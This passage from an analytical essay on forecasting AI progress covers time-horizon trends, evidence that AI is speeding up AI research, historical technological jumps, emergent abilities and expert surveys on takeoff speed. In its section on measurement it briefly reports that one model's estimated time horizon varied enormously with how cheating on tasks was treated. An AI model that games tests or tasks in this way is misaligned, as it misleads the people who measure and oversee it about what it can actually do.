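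The types of task where progress sped up also fit this explanation. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting companies have not focused on in training.

The acceleration should eventually fade if reinforcement learning caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, predicted a return to the seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large part of companies' compute. For example, if its share of training compute starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% after two years. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. Even a temporary acceleration has a lasting effect, because two years of 3.5-month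 doublings leave time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have.

The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no such slowdown by October 2026. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than expected, or AI's help with research may have started to make up for reinforcement learning's fading contribution. Either would produce the same straight line, so a steady public trend is not evidence that automation has had no effect.

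More training compute is another rival explanation, especially when one model scores far above the trend. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. A company can bring future gains forward by training a much larger model, but it can't increase compute fivefold every few months. Todd thought AI's contribution was too small to explain the result, since a realistic uplift of 1.6 would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR later found that Anthropic's internal index was rising about twice as fast, which makes a larger role for AI more plausible.

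An industry-wide trend can also speed up without any company speeding up. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. Similarly, a chart of the best available model's capabilities can steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

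### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI is speeding up research in general, the rate of real discoveries should rise too. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of slope in public records up to August 2026 and found the sharpest change in computer security.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Credited to or linked with AI in 2026 |
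|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | At least 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

Over a full year, these rates would be about 8, 11, 2.7 and 2.5 times those of 2025. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed rose by 45%. Many of the new discoveries may be minor, or attackers may not have started using them yet.

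Cunningham and Rush thought mathematics had probably sped up too, but found this hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. More papers don't necessarily mean more results, and Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no increase in theorems, tables or figures per paper. Solutions to well-known problems are better evidence. By August, AI had helped settle three questions from established lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, but Cunningham and Rush consider these solutions only weak evidence of acceleration.

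The study found no clear acceleration in any of seven public records of progress in algorithms, the area that matters most for the feedback loop. Stockfish, the chess program, continued to gain about 50 rating points a year, and its contributors credited a language model for only one change, which increased speed by 0.6%. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the five entries for which entrants credited AI account for a small share of the total progress.

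This is weak evidence against acceleration inside the companies, which have good reason to keep better training methods secret. Anthropic also limits how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps with building frontier AI, so outsiders may not be able to match what its staff can do. Companies have paid for large-scale searches for security flaws, and a similar effort on public algorithms might have produced a similar rise. The records show where people have used AI successfully, which depends on money and secrecy as well as on how capable AI is.

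### How a changed growth rate affects a forecast

Suppose AI has a two-hour time horizon and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 2,048 hours, roughly a person's working year. That requires ten doublings, which take 70 months if the doubling time is seven months and 35 months if it is three and a half. If the pace has doubled and the forecaster still uses the old rate, the predicted date will be almost three years too late.

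The error grows if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

| First doubling | All equally long | Each 10% shorter than the last | Each 20% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70 months | 46 months | 31 months |
| 3.5 months | 35 months | 23 months | 16 months |

Cotra applies the same logic to Anthropic and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A single measured change of pace can't confirm that the acceleration compounds.

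Such estimates can quickly look outdated, as Cotra's own forecast did. In mid-January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded her forecast had been much too low.

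But that measurement didn't prove her wrong, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, about the same as the previous model, to 66 hours, well beyond the high end of her forecast for December. Todd also noted that Opus 4.6 was on trend or slightly below it at an 80% success rate. Whether there was an acceleration therefore depended on which success rate was used.

### How long a break takes to show up

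Few models set a new record, so trend lines are based on few data points. METR's January 2026 update contains only 11 record-setting models. METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months for recent models, but that estimate used six data points.

If the doubling time fell today from 7 months to 3.5, the true time horizon would be one doubling above the old trend after seven months. The lower end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval is 1.2 doublings below the central estimate. A model measured that imprecisely wouldn't be clearly above the old trend until about eight months after the change. If progress sped up by only 20%, this would take more than three years.

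Comparing several models helps because they attempt the same tasks and so share some of the measurement error. Even so, the 2024 acceleration took about two years to confirm. METR published the first hint of it in March 2025 and a stronger estimate in January 2026, and Epoch AI published a formal comparison of curves in April 2026. If AI research automation caused a similar change in late 2025, analysts relying on public trends might not confirm it until late 2027.

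### Measurement is getting harder

In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that METR's older tasks are too short to measure the best models. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. According to Todd, the longest task takes about 30 hours, while an indirect estimate of Claude Mythos's time horizon was 40 hours.

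When a model succeeds at almost every task, small choices in the analysis have large effects on its estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would lengthen horizons by 28–47%. Decisions about cheating matter even more. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating was treated.

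Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that academics were shocked in 2024 when one set of graduate-level science questions cost about $100,000. At $100 an hour, having three people complete a 40-hour task costs $12,000, and a hundred such tasks cost $1.2 million. A hundred 1,000-hour tasks would cost $30 million. Each person would also need about six months to complete a task of that length. At the recent pace, the time horizon would double at least once in that time, so the test might be out of date before METR had finished timing people on it.

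METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For example, they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The wider range of tasks makes the results more relevant to real research but harder to compare with the earlier trend.

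Even accurate benchmark scores may overstate what AI can do at work. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Naam extrapolates from index scores to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best model in September 2026. He finds this 133 times as long as the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. He also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. The factor of 133 is very uncertain because the comparison extends METR's scale far beyond the tasks it covers, but the slower growth is a reason not to apply benchmark trends directly to research work.

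### Unreleased models

Public trends also lag behind the best models inside the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk assessment, but outsiders rarely get such access. Testing adds to the delay, since a time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one or two weeks. METR also doesn't evaluate every major release.

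A constant lag between internal use and public release makes public estimates out of date without changing the slope of the trend. If models reach the public four months after companies start using them, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the best internal model has twice the time horizon of the best public one. Forecasters can correct for this if they know the lag.

A changing lag also distorts the slope of the public trend. Suppose the lag grows from two months to six over a year. The public then sees only eight months' worth of internal progress in twelve months. If internal progress had sped up by 50%, the public trend would show no acceleration. If the lag instead shrank from six months to two, steady internal progress would look a third faster than it was.

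### How far ahead to extrapolate

The earlier example used doubling times of 7 months and 3.5 months, which roughly match the long-run and recent trends, respectively. The table compares how much time horizons would grow at each rate.

| Months ahead | Growth with 7-month doublings | Growth with 3.5-month doublings | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.8 |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 3.3 |
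| 24 | 11-fold | 116-fold | 11 |
| 36 | 35-fold | 1,250-fold | 35 |

For forecasts six months ahead, the choice of trend matters less than the uncertainty in measuring today's best models. A year ahead, the two rates still give a useful range of forecasts for programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's comparison of curves did not test predictions more than twelve months ahead, so there is little evidence that any of the curves are reliable beyond that.

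Predictions for two years ahead differ elevenfold, even without any further change in pace. Forecasters also have to judge whether gains from reinforcement learning will fade and how much AI will speed up research, and they can't determine either from the fitted line. If automation does speed up progress, even the one-year range may be too narrow. At twice the recent pace, a year would bring about seven doublings instead of three or four, taking AI well beyond the tasks on which anyone has measured it.

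## How often progress has jumped in the past

Extending a trend means assuming that progress won't suddenly depart from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, have argued for years about whether AI progress will suddenly depart from its trend. Both expect AI to eventually change the world very fast, but they disagree about what will happen just before that.

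### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) before anyone builds AGI, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. Even the worse version would radically transform the world, so very fast growth would begin before AGI and spread through the economy. Christiano calls the takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than growth of 3% a year, at which a doubling takes 23 years.

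Yudkowsky expects the intermediate stage to be missing or too short to matter. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes two reasons for this view. One is recursive self-improvement, and the other is a capability threshold that doesn't require it. Chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with people, yet only people build spacecraft, so a small change in design can apparently add a huge range of abilities. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness and will find useful intermediate designs. Yudkowsky answers that the threshold exists regardless of what evolution was selecting for, and that developers could run into it too.

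Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between them could be tiny, and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. A reactor that starts with 1,000 neutrons will have practically none left after 10,000 generations if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but about 22 million if each leads to 1.001.

The comparison with a reactor shows that a small, continuous change can determine whether a process dies out or explodes. But a reactor explodes quickly only because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number rises by just 1% after ten generations. A generation of AI models currently takes months, so crossing the threshold would be abrupt only if generations became very short or the growth factor soon rose well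 above 1.

### Smooth growth that outruns its observers

Continuous progress can fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considers an economy in which AI output simply adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output. The economy has also roughly doubled over the previous four years, so this case is borderline. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. In the four years before that, AI has made the economy just 12.5% larger. AI output stays on its exponential trend throughout, but anyone watching the economy would see little warning.

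Christiano raised his probability of failing the test from 30% to 40–50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary, and put the chance of a truly abrupt leap below 10%. He expects people and AI to be more productive together than separately, which would slow the takeoff.

Tom Davidson's compute-centred model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. It predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The European Union adopted its AI Act about three years after it was proposed, so a law proposed at the start of such a takeoff might pass around the time AI could do every job.

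### Jumps in 38 technological trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology and measured each by how many years early the progress arrived. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it exceeds 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged it a clear break from a well-established trend.

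According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching the web for abrupt-looking graphs. They then chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps and had usable data. In the resulting 38 trends, they found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Ten events caused the 14 discontinuities that were both large and robust. The sizes below come from AI Impacts, and most of the explanations come from Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*.

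| Event | What jumped | Years ahead | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition, with little demand |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed within weeks |
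| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten a distant city |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft range passed a threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design, very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physics, huge investment, a critical mass |
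| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rocket range passed a threshold |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | New class of materials |

Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aircraft flew about as fast as the best ocean liners of the time, but it couldn't fly far. Aircraft got faster every year without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could cover the 1,600 miles. When one could, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the similar jump with missiles, because a missile must travel very fast to coast across an ocean and rockets were visibly improving faster than aircraft.

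Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to past progress. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbola fitted the Royal Navy's ships better, but it implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, and about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

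Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Grace found sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress after it than before.

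### What the sample can support

Twelve of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined (32%) contained a large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it deliberately looked for jumps. These jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of trend, but they accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. He based his judgements mostly on encyclopedia articles, so this figure isn't reliable either. He raised the estimate to 30% for AI, but admitted that he had no principled method. He also noted that such figures might apply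 only while people do the research.

Christiano's view better describes the usual case in this record, since most of the trends had no clear jump even in a list of suspected jumps. The record also shows that thresholds of the kind Yudkowsky describes exist. The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs never got ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier often described as a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

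But measuring jumps in years of progress works badly for a field that moves as fast as AI. For a technology that improves 2% a year, a century of progress is a 7-fold gain. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so a 7-fold gain takes less than ten months, and even a ten-year discontinuity would require a 62-billion-fold leap. One participant in the discussion of Sempere's post calculated that a secret $1 trillion AI project, when the largest projects cost about $100 million, would have been just under four years ahead of trend, which is too little to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

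Grace also found that discontinuities were much more common in individual product features, such as ship size, than in other trends. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Particular AI skills should therefore jump more often than a broad capabilities index.

### Technologies that helped build their successors

Chips and compilers have long been used to build better chips and compilers, but AI Impacts' case studies include neither. Engineers drew early chips by hand. Software running on existing chips later took over most of the layout, and nobody could now place billions of transistors without it. Yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years for decades, so the feedback did not produce a lasting acceleration. The feedback may still have been strong. Bloom and colleagues found that chip progress kept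 getting harder, and without design software each doubling would presumably have required even more researchers.

Feedback can run out after one round, as it does with compilers. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a chip can run, and many compilers can translate their own code. If programmers change a compiler so that it produces faster programs, they can run it on its own code to get a faster compiler. Repeating this with the faster compiler brings no further speedup, because it applies the same rules and produces the same instructions. Further progress takes a new idea from a programmer. In the late 1990s, the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated that better compilers doubled the speed of programs only about every 18 years, or 4% a year.

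Both tools carry out designs, but people still come up with most of the ideas. They are useful precedents for AI that only writes code, and suggest that such AI could become indispensable without changing the overall trend in progress. They provide little evidence about AI that also chooses what to try next, which has no close historical precedent.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

Language models provide more direct evidence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. There was no model between the last two sizes, so the jump looks abrupt partly because so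 few models had been trained.

A model's failure at a task can also mislead forecasters. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about three times as many parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is correct. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes a task of *L* steps with probability:

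success = p^L

Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 43% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | 66% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% | 13% | 0% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 98% | 78% | 8% |

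On the 100-step task, the first two models look useless and the fifth succeeds more than half the time, even though the models improve steadily. Each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is roughly double the previous model's, so the time horizons would form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The first model would probably score zero on a test with only 50 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, they found that even the small GPT-3 models scored above chance at arithmetic. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

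A forecaster who tracks errors per step can see the rise coming, but an employer who needs all 100 steps done still sees success jump from 1.7% to 61% in three models. The formula also assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. If models learn to do so, success on long tasks may rise even faster.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that partial credit can be misleading, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They describe experiments by Du and colleagues in which models stayed near chance on some tests until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level, then improved quickly. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues concluded that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate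 the observed tipping point". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures also changed abruptly at the same moment. However, Berti and colleagues also report a study of thousands of public models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

Chance may explain why some of these findings seem to conflict. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models of each size that differed only in their random starting point. On some tasks, the models split into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that mostly failed. The probability of learning the skill still rose smoothly with model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that chance plays a similar role during training, where a skill appeared abruptly when the model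 learned which earlier words to draw on.

A company usually trains only one model at its largest size. If that model has a 30% chance of learning some skill, even a perfect forecaster can only give it a 30% chance. Across 100 independent skills with the same odds, the model will probably learn between 20 and 40, so luck would barely affect a broad index. The skills would not be independent at Yudkowsky's threshold, because one underlying improvement would bring many of them at once. The experiments on random jumps used small models and narrow tasks, so they can't rule out such a threshold.

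### Reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview

Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, are the best recent candidate for a jump. Epoch AI found that they started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast, much like the superconductors. METR estimates that the time horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, this would have taken 23 months, so in AI Impacts' terms progress was roughly 14 months early. But other models with intermediate horizons came out in between, and METR's scale may exaggerate gains in this range. The episode looks more like faster progress across several models than a jump by one.

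It is harder to tell whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR tested Mythos in May, its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, while an indirect estimate put Mythos at 40 hours. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, 16 hours would be slightly behind the trend and 40 hours about three months ahead. The uncertainty in the Opus figure alone is larger than that difference.

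Mythos also looks less like a jump on charts that include Anthropic's unreleased models, as Mowshowitz points out, and some of its gain probably came from its size. Similarly, GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters in 2020 as the largest earlier language model, which was only a few months old, yet its error at predicting text stayed close to the established trend. A large increase in spending can be mistaken for a technical advance, and forecasters who know the budget have less reason to be surprised.

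### Whether automation makes jumps likelier

Automated research could produce a threshold like the one in the history of flight, because under Amdahl's law the last tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace of research until they are automated too. But Christiano's argument for gradual progress also applies, since partial automation is already valuable and companies have a strong incentive to extend it step by step.

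Automation may affect what happens after a jump more than how often jumps occur. Suppose a lucky discovery doubles algorithmic efficiency overnight, and AI does all the research. In the Jones equation with β set to 1, growth then becomes 41% faster if the returns to research are 1.5, so progress keeps pulling further ahead of the old trend. If the returns are 0.7, growth becomes 19% slower and progress gradually falls back toward that trend.

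In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that the first case is close. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength as the earlier formula does, his estimate implies that AI's help makes progress only 11–25% faster in the long run. That is hard to reconcile with METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, unless much of the speedup came from extra compute for experiments. Naam still expects very fast progress, and says he could be wrong.

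Automation is more likely to enlarge the jumps that outsiders see, because faster progress inside a company makes each public release a bigger step. Benchmarks also add jumps, because scores on long tasks can stay near zero for several generations of models and then climb close to the maximum within two or three more.

People can also miss progress that is visible in principle. A critic of Sempere's list complained that almost any development looks continuous if you search enough archives, and asked whether progress in large ships looked continuous to people in Tokugawa Japan. Governments may be in a similar position if AI companies keep their best models internal. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that these companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does, so even a released model may do things inside the company that nobody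 outside has seen. Regular reports on internal models would make such surprises rarer, though they wouldn't give much warning if capabilities really did jump at some threshold.

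## What experts forecast and how they have done

There is no close precedent for AI that decides what to research next, so forecasts of its effects rely partly on expert judgement. Enough time has passed to check some of these judgements against what happened.

### What researchers expected in 2024

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews conducted for Epoch AI with eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities. All eight expected automation over the next five years to come mainly from engineering tasks, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two predicted that AI agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four fell in between. One researcher called a productivity gain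 of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

Two years later, the two optimists look more accurate. Agents at AI companies already write and run experiments, which they had expected by 2029. The 20–50% bound is harder to check. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. If they overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the real gain was 33%, within the bound.

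Owen also showed the researchers sample tasks, such as replacing one component of an existing model and retraining it. One thought an AI that could do this would automate 60% of their working time, while another thought it would save hours or days on a project lasting several months. So people can agree on what AI will be able to do but disagree about how much it will speed up research.

### The odds of a threefold acceleration

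A year later, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports the results. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, an acceleration factor of 3.

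The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought growth in computing power was unlikely to speed up much, so better methods would have to supply nearly all the extra progress. In the earlier example, training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Tripling the pace of progress without faster compute growth would then require efficiency to grow 432-fold a year, 5.5 times its usual pace.

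The participants also said how their answers would change if AI passed certain tests.

| Assumed result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people at day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some remain much more sceptical |

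METR concluded that AI success on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, but acceleration may have come before that success. In November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, while agents were still doing badly on open-ended research.

Progress may also be closer to the pilot's threshold than a doubling suggests. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when public measures of progress were already rising faster than before. If progress in that period was 1.5 times as fast as between 2018 and 2024, double that pace would be 3 times the 2018–2024 pace. The faster pace would still have to last two years, and nobody has measured it by the pilot's definition.

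### What people expect to follow

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. Both groups estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. That gap is at least 36-fold, compared with 2.5-fold for the acceleration itself.

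Experts' and superforecasters' estimates stayed far apart even when both groups were asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI research, because both raised their estimates by similar proportions. For example, tripling estimates of 18% and 0.5% gives 54% and 1.5%, which are still far apart. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. Better evidence that AI research has sped up would therefore do little to settle how the speed-up will affect the world.

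The exact numbers deserve little weight. With eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so one person changing their answer can move it. Participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and only one expert had a doctorate in computer science.

### Why the same data fit opposite views

Toner and colleagues describe a day-and-a-half workshop in July 2025 that included people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. They often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind.

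| Model | What AI automates | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of research, and eventually all of it | Research goes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as fast |
| Fizzle | A growing share of research | Each advance yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Some kinds of work but not others | The remaining human work limits the pace |
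| Expanding pie | Existing tasks, while progress keeps creating new ones for people | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

In all four models, AI does more of the research each year at first, and research may well speed up. The share of Anthropic's work that is highly automated rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which is therefore consistent with all four.

Each side can also explain away results that seem to contradict its view. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as evidence of a deep limit on their intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect a sudden improvement once developers fixed them. When AI automates more tasks, optimists expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. Sceptics reply that AI is automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so this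 progress only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

Evidence should change a forecaster's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one view than the other. Suppose a forecaster considers the fast and slow views equally likely to be right. Observing a result that had an 80% chance under the fast view and a 60% chance under the slow view would raise confidence in the fast view from 50% to 57%. If the result had only a 10% chance under the slow view, confidence would rise to 89%. Most data on automation so far are like the first result, which was fairly likely under both views.

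Toner and colleagues suggest some measurements that could separate the views. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, that would support the expanding-pie model. They also suggest measuring sample efficiency, which is how little data an AI needs to learn a new task. A highly sample-efficient AI could move quickly from AI research to other fields. If AI instead needs large amounts of data and slow trial and error in each field, large effects elsewhere would lag behind the automation of AI research. Despite their differences, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it now.

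### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra argues that if AI has already doubled the pace of progress, we can reasonably expect researchers to speed up further as AI improves. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) describes the pattern as a twofold speedup, then a fourfold one, then an eightfold one.

A simple calculation shows how such a pattern could produce superintelligence within a year. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace, and progress is now twice as fast. In the last two rows of the table, the next doubling happens today.

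| What happens to the pace | Time until superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Returns to the old pace after one year | 9 years |
| Stays at twice the old pace | 5 years |
| Doubles every year | 21 months |
| Doubles with every two old-pace years of progress | Just under 12 months |

In the last row, two years of progress at the old pace take six months, the next two take three months, and the next two take six weeks. The total never exceeds a year, however far away superintelligence is. The forecast of "within a year" therefore depends almost entirely on whether the acceleration keeps compounding, and very little on how hard superintelligence is to build.

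Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on compounding. But Linch thinks that even without compounding, superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 if the pace doubles only once.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards METR's estimate as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. An explosion requires better AI to add a lot of research labour, that labour to add a lot of total research effort, and that effort to produce much better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first step but changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of experiment compute could still appear later.

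Davidson argues that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration should become more confident in the third link, since something made progress faster. But Davidson overlooks the possibility that Anthropic bought more experiment compute. Research effort would then have risen without much help from AI, and explaining the acceleration would not require any link in the loop to be stronger than people thought.

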